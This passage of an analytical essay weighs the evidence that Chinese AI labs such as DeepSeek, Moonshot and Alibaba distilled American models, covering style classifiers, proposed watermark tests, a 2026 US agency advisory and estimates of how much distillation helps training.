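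A model trained on another model's outputs also picks up its style. The same researchers fine-tuned two base models, Llama and Gemma, on one set of ChatGPT dialogues. Accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It is much harder to infer from a similar style that one model learned from another.

The best-known attempt to infer from DeepSeek's behaviour what it was trained on came from Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text and so has an interest in the result. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three different classifiers to assign texts to the Claude, Gemini, Llama or OpenAI family of models, and accepted an answer only when all three agreed. The classifiers disagreed on about 1% of 200,000 new texts from those families. When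 they agreed, precision was 99.88%, meaning that almost every text assigned to a family came from it, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%.

Bitton and colleagues then tested the classifiers on texts from models they had not been trained on, using the same 13,000 prompts for each model. The classifiers assigned 74.2% of the texts from DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI and disagreed on nearly all the rest.

The error rate doesn't make the 74.2% almost certainly right, because it measures how often the classifiers confuse one familiar family with another. None of the four labels is correct for a text by DeepSeek, so the only right result is for the three classifiers to disagree. Finding out how often they wrongly agree about an unfamiliar model requires testing many unfamiliar models whose training is known. Thousands of texts from one model don't help much, because they all share that model's tendencies.

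The paper has three such models for comparison. The classifiers didn't agree on any text from Grok-1, but xAI had released it as a base model without fine-tuning for conversation, so it was unlikely to sound like ChatGPT anyway. They failed to agree on 65% of texts from Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, and assigned 26% to OpenAI. If Mixtral wasn't trained on OpenAI's outputs, the false-positive rate for its texts is 26%, hundreds of times the published rate. If it was, the test may be working, but the result for DeepSeek is less unusual than it looks.

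Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, is the most revealing comparison because its developers said they trained it heavily on text generated by OpenAI's GPT models. A test for distillation should have detected this, but the classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of Phi-4's texts. Bitton and colleagues took this as a sign that Phi-4 has a very distinct style. They may be right, but the test can still miss a model that learned from OpenAI's, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model did not. Phi-4's developers may have used GPT mostly to write textbook-like material and exercises, which would teach a model a good deal without teaching it to chat like ChatGPT.

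Other methods give Phi-4 a different result. Lee and colleagues had a language model score how closely various models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.102, Phi-4 scored 4.045 and Llama 3.1 scored 3.628. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored only 4.240. By this measure, V3 resembles GPT-4o about as much as Phi-4 does, and Phi-4 is known to have trained on GPT's text. But the score covers logical structure and content as well as style, and two good answers to the same maths problem will have similar structure and content whoever wrote them.

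"Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models", the source of the 97.1% result, also reports where the classifier placed a model's answers when that model was left out of its training. The classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and it tended to do the same with Claude's and Gemini's. So a strong resemblance to ChatGPT is common among American models too. Some of them may have learned from ChatGPT, as Musk admitted of xAI's, but ChatGPT might also just be closest to an average assistant. When ChatGPT was left out, the classifier assigned 55.9% of its answers to Phi-4, though nobody thinks ChatGPT learned from Phi-4. Resemblance doesn't show which of two models came first, or whether both learned from something else.

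### The best evidence from style

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) gave several leading models prompts from OpenHermes, a public collection used for fine-tuning, and trained a small classifier to tell the answers of each pair of models apart. It could do this fairly well for every pair except DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, where it was wrong 48.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A much stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time on this pair.

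V3 and GPT-4o were much easier to tell apart with prompts from two other public collections, Alpaca and UltraChat. A general resemblance between the models should appear with any prompts. A resemblance concentrated on one collection suggests, as Mansour and Heckel propose, that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's answers to that collection's prompts.

They also checked that distillation could produce such an effect. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 OpenHermes prompts, then tested it on different prompts from the same collection. The strong classifier's accuracy at telling Qwen's answers from GPT-4o's dropped from 97.4% to 79.8%.

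This is better evidence than V3 misidentifying itself, and it bears on fine-tuning, which DeepSeek's account of its web data doesn't cover. Mansour and Heckel still call it only a hint. Even if the hint is right, it wouldn't show how DeepSeek got the answers. Someone else might have generated and shared them, since developers often publish datasets of this kind.

A clear difference in style doesn't rule out training on another model's outputs either, since a model may learn a great deal from those outputs and still write in a recognisable way of its own. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on exactly the same data and could still tell their writing apart. Even a different random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training, could be enough to make their writing distinguishable. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026),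 in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, likewise found that distilled models keep detectable fingerprints.

A model's style also depends on the conversation so far. When Tian had one model continue a conversation that another had begun, the second model's replies moved towards the first's style. A classifier correctly recognised 97% of DeepSeek's replies as not being Claude's, but only 72% when DeepSeek had taken over the conversation from Claude. Comparisons of style therefore need to give each model the same conversation history, or the results may partly reflect differences in the history.

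### Fingerprints planted in advance

All these tests are limited because nobody knows how similar two unrelated models should be. A provider could avoid this problem by planting a pattern in its model's answers and then looking for it in the suspected student model's answers. Text watermarks such as Google's SynthID already plant such patterns, though usually to identify text that a model wrote.

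In a simple version, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the provider makes its model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count. A model that had never learned from marked text should choose a favoured word about half the time. If g of the n words tested are favoured, and each word is an independent trial, the number of standard deviations from chance is

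$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

Suppose a suspected student model writes 10,000 words and 5,200 of them are favoured. Chance alone would give about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the count is four standard deviations above that (z = 4). A result that high would occur by luck about once in 30,000 tests. Words in real text aren't fully independent, so a careful tester would also repeat the test with many random keys to see what scores chance produces.

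Marking a model's outputs works only if the student model learns the pattern, and there is reason to think it could. Mansour and Heckel took three open models, each pre-trained on a different collection of web text, and used a classifier trained only on the original collections to identify which model had generated a text. It was right 89.15% of the time, barely less often than on the original text. If such faint differences survive training, a deliberate pattern may too, provided that marked text makes up enough of the training data.

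Unlike style, a planted pattern would show which model had learned from the other. The chance of a coincidental match could also be measured and would be very small, because a model wouldn't reproduce a secret key by guessing a common name or sounding like an average assistant. If every customer's answers carried the same mark, a model could still pick it up from answers that had ended up on the web. A provider could address this by using a separate key for accounts it suspected. A student model that showed that key's pattern would almost certainly have learned from answers sent to those accounts, which account records alone can't show. Its developer might still have bought the answers from a reseller.

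A laboratory could try to remove the watermark by having another model reword the answers. Bitton and colleagues note that even small edits weaken some watermarks, and that factual answers are harder to watermark because there are fewer ways to phrase them. A provider would also have to show that it hadn't tried thousands of keys after the fact and published the one that fitted. It could do this by depositing the key with an independent body before the suspected training. Watermarking can't help with V3 unless OpenAI was already watermarking its answers in 2024.

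## How much of Chinese models' ability distillation can explain

In their joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of AI development at six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the collection, which is good evidence that the companies valued the data but doesn't show how much the data improved their models. The agencies published no measurement of that improvement.

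The agencies also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek had calculated the figure in its V3 report from 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, and had noted that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right about the omission, but the data may have been cheap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for output from its o1 model, that much text would have cost $240,000, about 4% of $5.6 million. The omission is large only if the true cost includes what OpenAI spent building the model that wrote the answers.

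### The dates in the advisory

The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve are too recent to have been used, because DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after R1. Grok 4 followed in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time.

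The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek reused both names. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. DeepSeek could have trained the May version of R1 on outputs from Claude 3.7 and the previews of Gemini 2.5. It never released another R1, so no version of R1 can have been trained on outputs from Grok 4, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek could have used those outputs to train V3.2, though V3.2 came out about half a year after the period the agencies give.

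The agencies probably compressed a longer record of collection into one sentence about DeepSeek's two best-known models. That collection may well have happened, but the models that caused the alarm in January 2025 were the original V3 and R1. For those two, the list supports little more than training on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which don't write out long reasoning as R1 does. The list omits o1, which does write out long reasoning, even though OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's reasoning traces, according to Interconnects.

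### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's top generally available model. Michael Kratsios of the White House had made the same accusation in July (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that if Kratsios was right, Moonshot had set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

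Xia's dates omit Fable 5's initial release, which came before the model returned to customers on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. Moonshot could therefore have collected some Fable data before then. It could also have added that data late in development, because fine-tuning on a few billion tokens takes far less time than pre-training.

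Even so, there was little time to use it. In August, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the first step in a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running extensive RL. He concluded that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, though it might help later models. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI researchers also objected to the accusation, citing the lack of evidence and K3's own technical innovations.

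Anthropic's disclosure gives the agencies little support on this point. Only one of the cases it published in September involved Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil that model but gave up because of its safeguards. Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Claude Opus. The agencies may have evidence from cloud providers or other companies that Anthropic doesn't have. Judging by the public evidence, K3 may well have learned from Claude, but more likely from Opus than from Fable.

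### How much text the laboratories collected

In February, Lambert estimated the number of tokens in the exchanges Anthropic had counted, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table uses the same assumption for the February counts and the larger ones from September.

| Laboratory and count | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February disclosure | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
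| Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 16.4 million | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121 billion | 303 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

For comparison, the supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

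Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax had taken a substantial amount, which could meaningfully improve post-training (everything after pre-training), though he doubted that it was crucial. His judgement about DeepSeek was debatable even then, since the upper estimate for its exchanges, 3.8 billion tokens, is close to what it had needed to distil R1 into smaller models. He had a better reason for discounting them, which was that much of DeepSeek's traffic looked like small experiments with grading and politically sensitive questions.

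The September counts make it much harder to argue that the volumes were modest. In two weeks DeepSeek took between six and fifteen times as much text as Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set contains. Alibaba took at least 75 times as much, or between a tenth and a quarter of V3's pre-training data.

These figures probably overstate the amount of distinct text, because a coding agent usually resends the whole conversation with every request. Suppose a session has 50 exchanges and each adds 500 tokens. The average exchange then contains 12,750 tokens, within Lambert's range, but the whole session has only 25,000 distinct tokens. If all of Alibaba's exchanges were like this, 151 million of them would yield about 75 billion distinct tokens. That is still nearly four times Olmo 3's set.

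Gains also don't grow in proportion to the amount of text. Lambert says a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts with high-quality answers, and that finding good prompts is often the hardest part. A laboratory with 151 million exchanges has far more than it needs for fine-tuning, and may use the surplus to clean and grade other data. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop RL environments and research model architecture. That could speed up Alibaba's work without any of Claude's answers entering the training data.

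### What distilled data does well

Distilled data helps most when a model is starting to learn a new kind of problem. Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A lab that lacks good training data for such problems can fine-tune its model on a frontier model's answers, and its model will at least start to approach the problems sensibly.

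This matters because RL needs some successful attempts to work with. For R1, DeepSeek had the model produce a group of G answers to each question and gave each answer a reward r. It then reinforced or discouraged each answer according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

When every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in G attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^G. With 16 attempts and a success rate of 0.1%, about 1.6% of questions give the model a correct answer to learn from. If fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning raises the success rate to 5%, 56% of questions do.

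Beren Millidge, an AI researcher at the company Zyphra, calls this use of distilled data a cold start. He thinks it is helpful but not essential, because a laboratory can sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones and train on those, though this takes more computing. In his view, the usual bottlenecks are building varied tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping the model from cheating. A teacher model's answers don't solve those problems, although Claude may help engineers write the code.

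A teacher model's outputs also can't replace the student model's own reinforcement learning (RL). Interconnects notes that most of the computing in RL goes to generating the student's own attempts. The lab needs the chips and software to run RL, and a base model strong enough to benefit from it.

### The two results in DeepSeek's R1 paper

DeepSeek's R1 paper has an experiment that supports Millidge. The company trained V3's base model with RL alone, rewarding correct final answers and a required format, without first showing it examples of reasoning. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. It sometimes mixed languages and its reasoning was hard to read, but it had learned to work through problems at length.

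Copying is a poor explanation for R1-Zero's 55-point jump during RL, because o1's raw reasoning was hidden and hardly any of it can have been online in 2024. But the OpenAI answers in V3's pre-training data may still have helped by making the base model easier to train.

A comparison in the same paper favours the other side. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL, and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The distilled model scored 72.6% on the AIME, against 47.0% for the RL model, and 57.2% against 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheaper and more effective for small models, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more RL.

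A lab with a mid-sized model and access to a strong teacher could therefore skip much of the RL that the teacher needed. The teacher would not have to belong to the same company, because DeepSeek fine-tuned the student on text alone, and anyone who could obtain the reasoning traces could have done the same. Epoch AI describes the method as using R1's full probabilities, but the R1 paper does not.

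The comparison doesn't show that distillation can replace RL in general. The student model was much smaller than R1, and RL alone had worked well on the large one. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, reached 79.5% on the same AIME through extensive RL after a cold start. At this size, the combination apparently did better than either method alone.

The most capable model is not always the best teacher. The OpenThoughts project, which builds open datasets for training reasoning models, found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the project's target benchmarks. Lambert says the Olmo team had similar trouble switching to stronger teachers. A Chinese laboratory that lost access to Claude might therefore lose less than Claude's benchmark lead suggests, because it could use a good open model instead.

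### Estimates of the gain

Just Security stresses that distillation cuts Chinese laboratories' costs, but concedes that the gain in ability is hard to measure from outside. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It hasn't published the figures, which would be the most useful evidence available.

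Epoch AI tentatively concludes from a rough estimate that distillation can make training several times more efficient. It cites Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but treats this as an upper bound on the gain from distillation, which was only part of the method. It also points to OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the small models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

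That would be a large saving, but Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made their computing three times as effective, and Anthropic gained nothing comparable, Anthropic would still have an advantage of more than three to one. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can close the whole gap. It also warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other work.

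The overall gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, tracks the gap using Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks. The best American model's lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP argues that the distillation campaigns do real harm, but it also credits Chinese engineering and accepts that benchmarks can't separate the two contributions.

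In 2023, ByteDance's founder reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rival models, and several smaller Chinese laboratories that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken the company, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. One would expect this if distillation helped a lot, but ByteDance is a single company, and its rivals may have had better researchers or different priorities.

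Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, sees distillation mainly as a shortcut to data. American labs buy worked solutions from human experts through companies such as Scale and Mercor, and he found no comparable industry in China. He expects losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, because China could build such an industry if there were demand. Millidge agrees, and thinks Chinese labs use models as teachers because human experts are slower and cost much more.

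Xu also argued that independent laboratories such as DeepSeek need distillation far more than laboratories inside large technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. Anthropic later attributed the largest distillation campaign against it to Alibaba, which has plenty of such data but still thought Claude's answers were worth tens of millions of requests a month. This is some evidence against the view that distillation hardly matters, though stolen cards and shared subscriptions may have made the requests cheap enough to be worthwhile for a small gain.

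Lambert's case for a limited effect is strongest for the newest models, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance and fine-tuning for less. He grants that distillation can bring large gains in a particular skill, and that it gives labs short of chips a way to use someone else's computing. Most of his argument is therefore compatible with the savings in time and money that Just Security describes, but not with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of development.

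### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Xu writes that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher, although he expects the people who build it to find other ways to get ahead. He is right about pure imitation, because a student trained to match a teacher's answers does best when it reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, including its mistakes.

Developers rarely train on a teacher's raw answers alone. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, a developer can ask for four independent answers and keep only those that pass a check. At least one will be correct for about 97% of the problems, so the student can train on solutions that are better than the teacher's typical answers. The student can also combine the strengths of several teachers and then improve through RL on its own attempts. As an example of a student overtaking its teacher, Interconnects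 cites a version of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, that was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. Lambert attributes this largely to distillation from Opus inside the company.

Distillation therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on a Chinese model's ability. To surpass the teacher, however, a laboratory needs good checks, RL and computing power of its own, which makes it hard to say how much of the result came from the teacher. In the cold-start example too, if RL would have failed without the teacher's data and the data would have achieved little without RL, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

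### How to measure the effect

A better question is how much more computing a laboratory would need without the American data. To answer it, researchers could take several copies of the same base model and fine-tune one on Claude's answers, another on an open model's answers to the same prompts, and a third on the base model's own checked answers. They would then give each copy the same RL tasks and test it at intervals on new problems. For any score s, the saving is

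$$M(s) = \frac{C_{\text{without}}(s)}{C_{\text{with}}(s)}$$

where each C is the total computing needed to reach that score. If the copy trained on Claude's answers needs 100 units and the one trained on its own answers needs 300, distillation has made training three times as efficient. If the copy trained on the open model's answers needs only 110, access to Claude in particular was worth just 10%. M would probably differ between mathematics, coding and physics, and it might fall as the amount of RL grows.

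The Chinese laboratories are best placed to run this experiment but have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic could run it on an open base model, and its unpublished research may already contain part of the answer.

Anthropic's new safeguards might provide weaker evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that, according to the company's early results, the safeguards reduce the data distillers can collect by 90–99%. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, the accused laboratories should fall behind over the next few generations of models, particularly in skills they used to distill from Claude. But a laboratory could keep using data it has already stored or distill another model instead, so steady progress wouldn't show that Claude's data had never mattered.
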